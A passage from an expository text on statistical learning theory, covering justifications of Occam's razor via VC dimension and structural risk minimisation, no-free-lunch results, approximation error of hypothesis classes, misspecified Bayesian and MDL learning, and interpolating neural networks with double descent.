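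The simplicity of a single rule also depends on the encoding. If an encoding reserves four-bit names for the ten coin-toss rules, each of them has a shorter description than any threshold with a long decimal. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual rules with their risk the way uniform convergence connects the capacity of a class with risk.

### The core argument for Occam's razor

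Sterkenburg's 2025 paper therefore defends a version of Occam's razor for classes. The argument runs as follows.

1. A class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For a given sample size, a lower VC dimension gives a tighter bound.
2. If uniform convergence holds, ERM very probably returns a rule close to the best in the class, and the empirical risk of that rule is a good indication of its risk.
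3. Someone who has to learn from data should want these guarantees, and should want them to be as strong as possible.
4. The designer should therefore express what is already known about the problem in a class of the lowest capacity that this knowledge allows.

The first two steps are mathematics, and the third is a judgement about what makes a method good. The argument supports a means to an end and does not depend on the pattern behind the data being simple.

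A class with one rule has VC dimension 0 and the strongest possible guarantee, but it leaves nothing to learn. A shopper who suspects that mangoes can be too soft as well as too hard should not choose thresholds instead of intervals just because thresholds have VC dimension 1 and intervals have VC dimension 2. Prior knowledge is usually a reason to choose a larger class, and the theory provides no method for translating that knowledge into a class.

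The philosopher Kevin Kelly rejects the third step. He thinks that Occam's razor should help scientists find the true theory, whereas these guarantees concern only the prediction of further cases from an unchanging source, and people may change the source when they act on a theory. Sterkenburg accepts these points as limits on the scope of statistical learning theory. The argument is for people who want to make predictions and who accept the assumption that the draws are independent and come from one P.

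### Structural risk minimisation

The core argument is little use to a designer who knows too little to choose a small class. *Structural risk minimisation* (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, uses the data to help choose the class. The designer starts with a sequence of classes H₁, H₂ and so on, each of finite VC dimension. For example, class k might contain the polynomial separators of degree k, in which case the union of all the classes has infinite VC dimension. The designer also gives each class k a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to at most 1.

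If the bound for class k has a failure probability of w_k × δ, the union bound keeps the total at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between risk and empirical risk is then, for every rule in every class at once, at most a constant times

√((d_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where d_k is the VC dimension of class k. SRM treats this quantity as a penalty and returns the rule with the lowest sum of empirical risk and penalty. Giving up some fit to the sample in exchange for a lower penalty is a form of *regularisation*.

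In the running example, let H₁ be the thresholds and H₂ the intervals, with weights of one half, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1. For 1,000 observations the penalties are 0.068 and 0.075, so SRM chooses an interval only if it gets at least seven more labels right than the best threshold. Under G1 this requires the interval to cut off a stretch at the right-hand end where wrong labels outnumber correct ones by seven, which has a probability of about one in five million. Under G2 the best interval gets about 240 more labels right. SRM therefore almost always returns a threshold under G1 and an interval under G2, even though the generator is not one of its inputs.

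SRM also guarantees, with the same probability, that the risk of its rule exceeds that of any other rule h in the sequence by at most twice the penalty for the class of h. The designer does not know which class contains the best rule, so cannot work out in advance how strong this guarantee will be.

Sterkenburg's 2026 paper extends the core argument to this method with two premises. The first is that a learner has to trade fit for simplicity to have guarantees of this kind when the class is too complex for uniform convergence. The second is that one should aim to have them. It follows that one should regularise.

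Part of the support for the first premise is a new theorem about the limits of plain ERM. Let H have infinite VC dimension and let h be any rule in it. For each large enough n, suppose we draw n instances uniformly from 2n points that H shatters, and each label agrees with h with probability 2/3. About 61 per cent of the observations are of instances that occur only once. ERM fits all of those labels, including the third or so that are wrong. With probability above 1/45, its risk exceeds that of h by at least 1/48, however large n is. Therefore, no sample size chosen without knowledge of P is enough for ERM to compete with h.

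The theorem does not rule out all other methods. Sterkenburg concedes that cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the sample and tests on the rest, might achieve similar guarantees without an explicit penalty. The first premise is therefore an unproved but plausible generalisation from ERM and SRM.

### The charge of circularity

The designer chooses the order of the classes, so the complexity penalty may build in an assumption about the world. In 2022, Falco Bargagli Stoffi and two co-authors compared ERM and SRM on a simple class and a complex class. SRM had the better bound when the data came from the simple class, and ERM did when they came from the complex one. The philosopher John Norton argues that talk of simplicity in induction refers indirectly to particular background facts. On this view, a penalty works only if the classes it favours happen to match the subject.

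Sterkenburg replies that regularisation is a good strategy even for someone who doubts the ordering, because it risks little and may gain a lot. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights, and δ is 0.05. If the best rule is in class 25, the bound for SRM is 56 per cent of the bound for ERM over the largest class. If the best rule is in class 100, the bound for SRM is only 2 per cent higher than the bound for ERM. SRM has the better bound for 95 of the 100 classes.

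If the bound for ERM was already useless, a bound that is 2 per cent worse is useless too. The designer can see signs of this in the result. If SRM returns a rule with high empirical risk, or one from a late class, the ordering was probably a poor match for the data and the designer should try another. This reply answers the charge of circularity because it does not require early classes to be more likely to contain good rules. But it compares upper bounds, and the method with the better bound may not have the lower risk on a particular problem.

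The choice of weights offers another way to bring simplicity in. SRM can put every rule in a class of its own, so that only the weights distinguish them. If no description is the beginning of another, a rule with a description of b bits can have the weight 2^(−b), and the penalty becomes

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

At δ = 0.05 and 10,000 observations, the penalty is 0.06 for a rule of 100 bits and 0.59 for a rule of 10,000 bits. The guarantee holds for any encoding, and a different one would give the small penalty to different rules, so the bound does not prove that short rules are more reliable. The only condition is that the designer fixes the encoding before seeing the sample. Otherwise the designer could give the shortest description to whichever rule fits the sample perfectly, and the bound would no longer apply.

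### Absolute and model-relative justification

Domingos argued in 1999 that no-free-lunch theorems refute any general preference for simpler hypotheses. For every domain in which the simpler of two hypotheses predicts better, there is another in which it predicts worse. Domingos added that PAC guarantees apply to small sets of hypotheses chosen in advance, and that if one of them fits the data, it does so "by good fortune". The theory includes no method for choosing the set.

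Sterkenburg agrees with both points and limits the claim accordingly. In a 2021 paper, Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald had distinguished an *absolute* justification, which would show that a method works in every domain, from a *model-relative* one, which shows that it works well relative to the assumptions it is given. ERM takes two inputs, a sample and a class. Fixing the class gives a particular learner, and by the no-free-lunch theorem there is a generator on which that learner does badly. For every class of finite VC dimension, the general method is still guaranteed to find a rule close to the best in that class.

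ERM over thresholds meets this guarantee under both G1 and G2, even though the best threshold predicts poorly under G2. The shopper cannot tell from the guarantee which generator is producing the data.

A model-relative justification will not satisfy a sceptic who demands a reason to trust the hypothesis class itself. Sterkenburg answers that inquiry always starts from some beliefs, and that it is useful to know how to proceed from them. This account fits current practice only loosely, because engineers who build neural networks often find an architecture by trial and error, without being able to say what assumptions it expresses.

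### Is the world simple?

Another response to the no-free-lunch theorems is to argue that the troublesome generators hardly ever occur. One version of the theorem averages over all possible labellings with equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter object that this makes past observations worthless as evidence. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. They instead use a distribution due to Ray Solomonoff, which gives more weight to labellings that short programs can generate. They prove that some learner then has an expected error below one half on unseen instances, at least when the set of instances is large and all but a fixed number of them are labelled.

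They call this result extremely weak. It relies mainly on the constant labelling, whose probability stays fixed however many instances there are. A learner that sees only 1s and keeps predicting 1 gains enough from that case to beat guessing.

Their stronger result concerns a learner that returns the simplest labelling consistent with its data. If the true labelling has complexity K and the learner sees the labels of m randomly selected instances, its error on the rest is at most about 2K/m when m is a small share of the total. For K = 500 and m = 10,000 this is 0.1, before adding some constants. The bound depends on the selection being random. For example, if the instances are the sixteen strings of four bits and the label is the first bit, a learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and be wrong about the other eight. A learner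 that always returns the simplest consistent labelling is impossible to run exactly, because it has to compute a version of Kolmogorov complexity.

Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on real labelled datasets and used the predicted probabilities to encode the labels, so that labels predicted confidently and correctly took few bits. For most of the tables they tried, and for two collections of images, the encoded labels, the compressed network and the decoding program together took fewer bits than a plain list of the labels. By comparison, fewer than one coin-toss sequence in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The description-length bound was also informative when they trained image networks on tables about subjects such as flight delays. They conclude that real datasets share a low-complexity structure, and that the no-free-lunch theorems should not influence how people build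 models.

These results rest on a further assumption about data generators, so they do not supply the absolute justification that Domingos ruled out. The fundamental theorem holds for every P, but a result that weights some generators more than others applies to actual problems only if the weights are roughly right. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their assumption is a bias towards certain problems, though they consider it a universal one because it favours no particular kind of structure.

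Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt the general claim that the world is simple. They also point out that the claim cannot explain the success of machine learning if that success is the evidence for it. Part of the simplicity may come from the people who select, measure and tidy the data. The compression experiments show that the labels in the tested datasets are far from random, but not that the simplest rule that fits is usually the best one.

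Even if generators favour simplicity, a learner can be misled. Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, assume that datasets come from a Solomonoff-type distribution, which gives simpler datasets more weight. A large dataset may still come from a process more complex than the learner. The learner can then find a simple model that passes all its own tests on the available data, including data held back for testing, but fails unpredictably on new data. The researchers call this a "simplicity bubble".

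They prove that, for every learner, there is a size beyond which some deceptive dataset is at least as probable as any other particular dataset of that size or larger, up to a constant factor that depends on the learner. The theorem compares single datasets, so it does not imply that deceptive datasets are together more probable than harmless ones. The required size also involves the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a bubble at the sizes people work with. The theorem is consistent with uniform convergence, which assumes independent draws from one distribution P.

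## Expressive power relative to the concept class

The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1 whatever the data generator. A threshold is the Bayes rule under G1, but under G2 the best threshold has a risk 0.24 above the Bayes risk. Whether a hypothesis class H is rich enough for a problem therefore depends on the concept class C as well as on H.

### Worst-case and average approximation error

For a single generator P, the approximation error measures how far the best rules in H fall short of the Bayes risk, written R\*(P) below. Its largest value over the concept class is the *worst-case approximation error* of H over C:

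A(H, C) = sup over P in C of [inf R_P(H) − R\*(P)].

The lower this number, the greater the expressive power of H relative to C. It is 0 when, for each generator in C, H contains rules whose risk equals the Bayes risk or comes arbitrarily close to it.

An averaged version replaces the supremum with an expectation. It needs a probability distribution π that gives each generator in C a weight:

A_π(H, C) = E[inf R_P(H) − R\*(P)], with P drawn from π.

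These formulas are two ways to make an informal idea exact. The literature has no agreed measure, and some authors use quite different ones.

Adding rules to H never raises A(H, C), and adding generators to C never lowers it. The average also never rises as H grows, but it can move either way as C grows, because the weights change too. Subtracting the Bayes risk keeps label noise out of the measure. For example, a generator that assigns labels by fair coin flips contributes 0, because every rule is then as good as the Bayes rule.

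### The same thresholds over different concept classes

Suppose instances are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label has a 0.1 probability of being flipped. A rule that disagrees with the true pattern on a fraction r of instances then has risk 0.8r above the Bayes risk. Let H be the class of thresholds.

If C contains the generators whose pattern is a threshold, A(H, C) is 0, because the true pattern is always in H.

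Now keep H the same and let C contain the generators whose pattern is an interval from a to b. The best rule in H is always either the threshold at a, which is wrong on everything above b (a fraction 1 − b), or the rule that never predicts 1, which is wrong on the interval itself (a fraction b − a). The smaller of these fractions is largest for the interval from 0 to 0.5, where both are one half. The approximation error there is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the best threshold has risk 0.5 and predicts no better than a coin flip.

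The average over intervals is much lower. If the two endpoints are independent and uniform, the smaller of the two fractions is 1/6 on average, and the average approximation error is about 0.13.

The next table gives the worst case for larger classes. Each of the last four columns covers one concept class, named after its patterns before the 10 per cent noise is added.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Thresholds | Intervals | Unions of two intervals | Unions of any finite number |
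|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Intervals | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Unions of up to two intervals | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The value 0.27 comes from a pattern that labels the outer thirds 1 and the middle third 0, because every interval mislabels at least a third of the instances. In the last column, the labels can alternate across thousands of narrow bands, and one or two intervals can follow only a few of these alternations. No entry can exceed 0.40, since either "always 0" or "always 1" agrees with any pattern on at least half of the instances. Going from thresholds to intervals removes all the error for the second concept class and none for the last, although the VC dimension rises from 1 to 2 both times.

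### A cubic curve

The same effect occurs in regression. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let y be x³ plus noise with mean 0 and variance 0.01. Under the squared loss, the Bayes risk is 0.01. The best line is y = 0.6x. Its average squared distance from the curve y = x³ is 1/7 − 3/25 = 4/175, or about 0.023, so its risk is about 0.033. The classes of polynomials of degree at most 3 and at most 10 both contain x³, so the lowest risk in each is 0.01.

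The last column of the table gives the approximate average estimation error of least squares (ERM for the squared loss) with 1,000 observations.

| Maximum degree | Parameters | Infimum risk | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.00008 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.00013 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.00011 |

A degree-10 polynomial has seven more parameters than a cubic, which nearly triples the estimation error without adding any expressive power relative to the concept class. Adding a squared term to the line doesn't increase its relative expressive power either, because x² is uncorrelated with x³ on this range. The line has a larger estimation error than the cubic, even though it has fewer parameters, because its misfit acts as additional noise.

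Degree-10 polynomials have an advantage over cubics only if C contains curves that no cubic can match exactly. If C also contains y = x⁵, the worst-case approximation error of cubics rises to about 0.0015, while that of degree-10 polynomials stays at 0. The worst-case error can also be infinite under the squared loss. If C contains y = ax³ for every number a, the error of the best line is 0.023a², which has no upper limit.

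### Related definitions

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, use almost the same worst-case quantity. Each member of their concept class pairs a target function with a distribution of instances. They take the lowest loss in H for each pair, then the largest of these losses over the class. They do not subtract the Bayes risk, which is 0 in their setting because the target fixes every label. They show that a learner's worst expected loss is at least the larger of its worst approximation error and its worst learning error, and at most their sum, so both errors must be small for the loss to be small.

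One of their examples concerns *parities*. An instance is a list of k bits, and a parity labels it +1 or −1 according to whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is even or odd. H contains linear predictors, which are weighted sums of N fixed features with values between −1 and 1, and the weight vector has norm at most B. When instances are drawn uniformly, the 2^k parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of any single feature with all of them add up to at most 1. Some parity therefore has a correlation of at most B√(N/2^k) with every predictor in H. For 40 bits, 10,000 features and B = 100, this bound is less than 0.01.

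Their main loss is the hinge loss, which is 1 − yh(x) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. On that parity, every predictor in H has a hinge loss above 0.99, and predicting 0 everywhere has a loss of 1. So any ten thousand features are nearly useless over this concept class. If C instead contained only patterns that match one of the features exactly, the same H would have an approximation error of 0.

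Approximation theory studies how well a family of functions can approximate a target, without any noisy labels. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) takes the supremum of the error over a "model class" K, which incorporates what is known about the target, such as the range of frequencies in a signal. K corresponds to a concept class in learning theory. A method is universal if its error over every such K tends to 0. Two universal methods can still be ranked by how fast their errors fall over a particular K, but the ranking applies only to that K. The paper also mentions averaging the error over K instead of taking the supremum.

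*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) uses a stricter, yes-or-no notion. A class expresses a labelling only if one of its functions labels every instance correctly, however improbable the instance. By this standard, thresholds cannot express an interval, even if they disagree with it on only a millionth of all instances. Zhao stresses that expressibility is informative only for a restricted class of functions. The class of all functions expresses every labelling, including those that no computer program can compute.

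### The smallest network that can express the data

Another approach measures how large a model must be to express the data, rather than how much error remains at a given size. A *two-layer neural network* of width W computes W weighted sums of the instance's coordinates, adds a constant to each, and applies a fixed *activation function* to each result. Its output is a weighted sum of the resulting values plus a constant, and the sign of the output is the predicted label, +1 or −1.

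Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, say that a network expresses a distribution P with confidence c if, with probability 1, its output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least c. The smallest width W₀ that makes this possible can serve as a measure of P's complexity, though it also depends on the activation function.

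Their main theorem concerns ERM over networks of width W, where W is larger than W₀. Let k be the number of coordinates, n the number of observations and L the steepest slope of the activation function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new cases that the learned network gets wrong is at most a constant times

W₀/(cW) + kL(W₀ + c)√(log 4k)/(c√n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

With the other quantities fixed, a width proportional to W₀ and a sample size proportional to W₀² are enough to reach a given accuracy. Extra width never makes this bound worse, because W appears only in a denominator. In outline, a wide network can hold about W/W₀ copies of the small expressing network, and their outputs add up to a confidence of about cW/W₀. The capacity of the wide class also grows in proportion to W, but the bound depends on the ratio of capacity to confidence, where W cancels.

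The theorem has several assumptions:

- The two labels occur at instances separated by some positive distance, and there is no label noise.
- All the network's parameters lie between −1 and 1.
- Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−yF(x))), where F(x) is the network's output. If it only gets within a factor q of the minimum, the first term is multiplied by q.
- The network has two layers. For deeper networks, Yu and colleagues prove that sufficient sizes exist but not what they are.

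G1 violates the first assumption because of its random errors. It would still do so without them, because its two labels meet at 0.4.

The lower bounds are weaker. For every W₀, some distribution that a network of width W₀ can classify perfectly requires a sample at least proportional to the VC dimension of networks of that width. For the activation function *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0, that dimension is at least of order kW₀. With smaller samples, some empirical risk minimiser has a high error, however wide the trained network is. This lower bound grows with W₀, while the upper bound grows with W₀². A further theorem covers every separated distribution, but its lower bound on the sample size is very small. If ReLU networks with a million units cannot perfectly classify a distribution on ten coordinates, the theorem rules out only samples of 14 observations or fewer.

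The role of the activation function is clearest in an example with 1,000 equally probable points on the diagonal of a 1,000-dimensional cube. Every coordinate of point i is i/1,000, and its label is +1 if i is odd and −1 if i is even. A ReLU network needs at least 500 units to classify all the points correctly. With 50 or fewer observations, some ReLU network that minimises the empirical risk classifies at most 60 per cent of the points correctly.

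With the activation function sin(πx), a single unit is enough. It adds up the coordinates to get i and subtracts one half, and sin(π(i − ½)) is 1 for odd i and −1 for even i. By Yu and colleagues' bound, 22 observations are then enough, with probability 0.95, for every minimiser of width 2 or more to be right on all 1,000 points. They warn against concluding that one activation function is better in general. On very simple distributions, different activation functions perform similarly.

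### Measures built on the share of suitable rules

A class may contain a good rule that is hard to find. Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, therefore measure how much of a class's parameter space produces functions close to a given target. They draw the parameters at random from a prior distribution and find the probability that the resulting function is within a mean squared distance ε² of the target. They define the target's complexity relative to the class as the negative logarithm of this probability. Dividing this complexity by ln(1/ε) and letting ε tend to 0 gives a limiting value.

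A polynomial of degree up to 10 can be written as a weighted sum of 11 uncorrelated basis functions. The suitable weights then form an 11-dimensional ball of radius ε, whose probability shrinks like ε¹¹, so the limiting complexity is 11 for every target in the class, even a constant. This agrees with the cubic example, where fitting a simple curve with a degree-10 polynomial still meant fitting 11 parameters.

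For networks with one layer of ReLU units, by contrast, the limiting complexity of a target made of straight segments is its number of changes of slope, so simpler targets have lower complexity within the same class. Głuch and Urbanke use this complexity to bound the excess risk of a learner that draws its parameters from a Bayesian posterior, assuming that the class contains the target and the noise is Gaussian. They add that this complexity explains an advantage of neural networks only to the extent that real targets are simple.

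The *inductive bias complexity* of Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measures the difficulty of a task independently of any particular model. It starts from a very broad space of hypotheses with a uniform distribution over them, and is defined as

−log Pr(the test error is at most ε, given that the hypothesis fits the training data).

Suppose there are 20 equally probable instances, the broad space contains all 2²⁰ labellings, and the training data give the labels of ten of them. Of the 1,024 labellings that fit, 56 make at most two mistakes, so reaching a test error of 0.1 takes log₂(1,024/56), or about 4.2 bits, of information beyond the data. Reaching an error of 0 takes 10 bits. The designer has to supply this information by choosing a suitable model class.

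Boopathy and colleagues estimate an upper bound on this quantity for real tasks. They assume, among other things, that small changes to a model have limited effects on its outputs. For classification, they also treat each class as points spread evenly over a separate sphere. The estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the data vary, but only polynomially with the level of detail in each dimension. The estimates for three standard image collections fall in the expected order, with handwritten digits (MNIST) easiest, small photographs (CIFAR-10) next and the large ImageNet collection hardest.

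Boopathy and colleagues distinguish their measure from the expressivity of a model class, because a less constrained class can supply more of the required bias if its extra freedom suits the task. They found that certain vision transformers generalised better on ImageNet than convolutional networks, which arguably have stronger built-in constraints. Their figures are meant to show trends rather than exact amounts. The figures also depend on the broad space and on which distribution over it is treated as uniform, a choice much like the choice of weights in A_π.

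### Enough expressive power but poor learning

A hypothesis class can approximate C perfectly and still be useless to a particular learner. Let H contain all finite unions of intervals. Its worst-case approximation error over noisy intervals is 0, the same as for the class of intervals. But ERM over H can return a rule that memorises the sample, predicting 1 only in a tiny interval around each instance that was labelled 1. Under G1, that rule's risk is about 0.58 at every sample size.

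This is not a defect in the definition, because A(H, C) covers only the approximation error, and the estimation error is bounded separately. The learner also doesn't have to search all of a large H. If it knows that C contains only noisy intervals, it can run ERM over intervals alone. In Hu and Peale's example, a learner that uses C needs no data, but ERM over either of the two classes can do badly on a small sample.

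Learning can also fail when training minimises a different loss from the one used to measure error. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, a ReLU network of a certain width has accuracy of at least 99 per cent, but every network of that width that minimises the cross-entropy on a large enough sample has accuracy of at most 60 per cent. The approximation error under the zero–one loss is therefore at most 0.01, even though training gives a much larger error. The distributions contain a few outliers, which a small network can fit only by misclassifying many ordinary cases. Widening the network solves the problem because it can then fit both.

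Parities are hard for linear predictors to approximate because they are uncorrelated with one another, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show that this also makes them hard to learn by gradient descent. Putting every parity into H would reduce the approximation error to 0 but would not remove this computational difficulty.

### Misspecified models and unlimited data

A sensible method can fail to find the best rule in H, no matter how large the sample. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a problem in which this happens to two respected methods, Bayesian inference and the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle. MDL picks the rule that minimises the number of bits needed to name the rule plus the number needed to list the labels it gets wrong.

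Each instance in the construction is an infinite list of binary features, and rule k uses the value of feature k as its prediction. Rule 0 has risk 0.2, and all the others have a higher risk, say 0.35. These other rules are all correct on 30 per cent of instances. On the remaining 70 per cent, each is independently correct with probability one half. Naming rule k takes about log₂ k bits.

In a sample of n observations, about 0.7n are hard, and a given bad rule classifies them all correctly by chance with probability 2^(−0.7n). Some bad rule among roughly the first 2^(0.7n) will therefore fit the whole sample, and naming it takes about 0.7n bits. Rule 0 takes few bits to name, but listing its errors takes about 0.72n bits, where 0.72 is the entropy of an event with probability 0.2. For 100,000 observations, the totals are about 70,000 bits for the bad rule and 72,200 for rule 0. Both totals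 grow in proportion to n, so MDL still selects a bad rule as n grows. The gap in risk can come arbitrarily close to 0.16.

The Bayesian version fails for a related reason. To apply Bayes' theorem to rules, Grünwald and Langford use a standard conversion that assumes the correct rule errs at the same rate on all instances. In a variant of their construction, rule 0 never errs on easy instances and errs on about 29 per cent of hard ones. Rule 0 is then the Bayes rule, so the approximation error of H is 0, but both methods still fail.

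The Bayesian model in this variant is *misspecified* because it implies the wrong concept class, one that contains only generators with a constant error rate. If the error rate were constant, the posterior would concentrate on the right rule, by a classical theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

Grünwald and Langford note that their result applies only to particular forms of both methods. It also requires an H of infinite VC dimension and a prior that falls slowly enough that rules late in the ordering are not heavily penalised. If the VC dimension is finite, the posterior does converge to the best rule. They also show that minimising empirical risk plus a penalty like that of structural risk minimisation succeeds with the same rules and prior.

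In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) worked out how bad the failure can be. They multiply the bits needed to name a rule by a weight λ before adding the bits for its errors, so λ = 1 is ordinary MDL. If the best rule has risk r, and H(r) is the binary entropy of r, the worst limiting risk for λ between 0 and 1 is 1 − 2^(−H(r)/λ). The table gives the worst case over all priors and generators when r is 0.2.

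| Weight on naming the rule | Worst limiting risk |
|---|---|
| Tends to 0 as n grows | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| Grows like √n | 0.20 |
| More than 10n | 0.50 |

No fixed weight guarantees the best risk, but a weight that grows like √n does. This choice corresponds roughly to structural risk minimisation. If the weight grows too fast, the learner ignores the data. H is the same in every row, so the remedy is to change how the learner trades fit against simplicity.

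Misspecification affects regression too. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data whose noise varied between instances and analysed them with a model that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more parameters. They obtained encouraging results by raising the likelihood to a power chosen from the data. This power was usually below 1, which reduces the influence of the data relative to the prior.

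Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct a wrong model. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the member of the model closest to the true generator in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If someone fits lines with Gaussian noise to the cubic data, the posterior for the slope concentrates around 0.6 as the sample grows. It also understates the uncertainty, since slopes estimated from repeated large samples would vary about 17 per cent more than it implies. Jewson describes methods that correct the stated uncertainty or replace the likelihood with another loss. These can make the answer more reliable, but a class of lines still cannot fit a cubic.

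### Where the concept class comes from

A(H, C) is only as relevant as C, and no sample determines C. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of bowls of oatmeal described by three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds still faces four possible labellings of the other two. Any pair of predictions for those two is right on both under one labelling, wrong on both under another, and right on one under the remaining two. The six known labels favour one pair of predictions over another only when combined with an assumption about which labellings are possible or probable.

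This does not mean that all choices are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving the four labellings equal weight is an assumption that makes learning impossible. They add that, by the model-relative standard described earlier, minimising the empirical risk is still better than maximising it.

Data can also show that a hypothesis class lacks expressive power, but not that it has enough. A large sample from G2 would show that the lowest risk is about 0.34 for thresholds and 0.10 for intervals. Since the Bayes risk cannot exceed 0.10, thresholds have an approximation error of at least 0.24 under G2, and therefore over every C that contains G2. No sample could show that intervals have an approximation error of 0, because the Bayes risk might be lower than 0.10 and C may contain generators other than the one that produced the data.

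## Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly

Many neural networks reach an empirical risk of 0 and still predict new cases well. A rule *interpolates* a sample if it fits every label in it. The memorising rule also interpolates, and its risk can be high, so a rule that fits its sample perfectly may predict new cases well or badly.

### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random class and trained again, keeping the images, architecture and training settings the same. The table shows accuracies in per cent without explicit regularisation, where guessing would score about 10.

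| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

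Networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

Without regularisation, a network trained on the true ImageNet labels still performed far better than chance. Switching off all three of the usual methods lowered its test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, whereas guessing would score 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

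They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct instances with d coordinates. The construction projects the instances onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each instance a unit that is active only from just before its point onwards. Setting the units' output weights from left to right corrects the prediction at each point without changing earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 coordinates, 102,352 weights are enough, about 6 per cent as many as in the small Inception network.

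One possible reply is that training reaches only a small, simple part of H, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the results on random labels are evidence against this. If the reachable rules had low capacity, the networks would have had a high training error on those labels.

### A lower bound on the gap

Suppose P has Bayes risk q and the learned rule ĥ has empirical risk 0. Its generalisation gap is then

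R_P(ĥ) − R_S(ĥ) = R_P(ĥ) ≥ q.

This holds at every sample size, so with noisy labels no valid bound on the gap of an interpolating learner can tend to 0. The excess over the Bayes risk is the gap minus q, which can still be 0. A bound on the gap shows that the excess is below 0.01 only if the bound is below q + 0.01, and bounds based on VC dimension do not depend on q.

Under G1, q is 0.10. The table compares three rules that repeat the recorded label at every sampled instance. The first and last rules appeared earlier. The figures are for large samples.

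| Prediction elsewhere | Empirical risk | Gap | Excess over Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold at 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The label of the nearest sampled instance | 0 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the new label and its neighbour's label nearly always follow the same pattern, so they differ when random error has reversed exactly one of them. This happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls overfitting "benign" when it does almost no harm, as in the first row, and "tempered" when it clearly does harm but leaves the rule roughly right, as in the second.

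A bound that uses only the hypothesis class, the images and the sample size has the same value for random labels as for true ones. In the random-label experiments, the small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 0.90, so any such bound must be at least about 0.90 for the true labels too. The measured gap for the true labels is 0.14, so the bound is valid but too loose to be useful.

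### Double descent

Textbooks describe risk as a U-shaped function of the size of the hypothesis class, because small classes underfit and large ones overfit. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues extended the curve past the point where the class can fit every training label. In one experiment, they used least squares to fit weighted sums of N random wave-shaped functions to 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. When many sets of weights fitted perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

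As the number of functions, N, grew, the test risk fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the class could only just fit the sample and the resulting classifier had no predictive ability. With more functions, the risk fell again, below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limiting case of infinitely many functions. Belkin and colleagues called this curve *double descent*. They found a similar curve for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, the network had 40,000 values to fit, and it reached a perfect fit at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units.

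Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 observations, the instances have p independent standard normal coordinates, and the label noise has variance 1. Fitting the noise adds p/(99 − p) to the average risk when p is below 99. When p is above 101, fitting it with the smallest-norm interpolator adds 100/(p − 101).

| Coordinates p | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
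| Risk added by fitting noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

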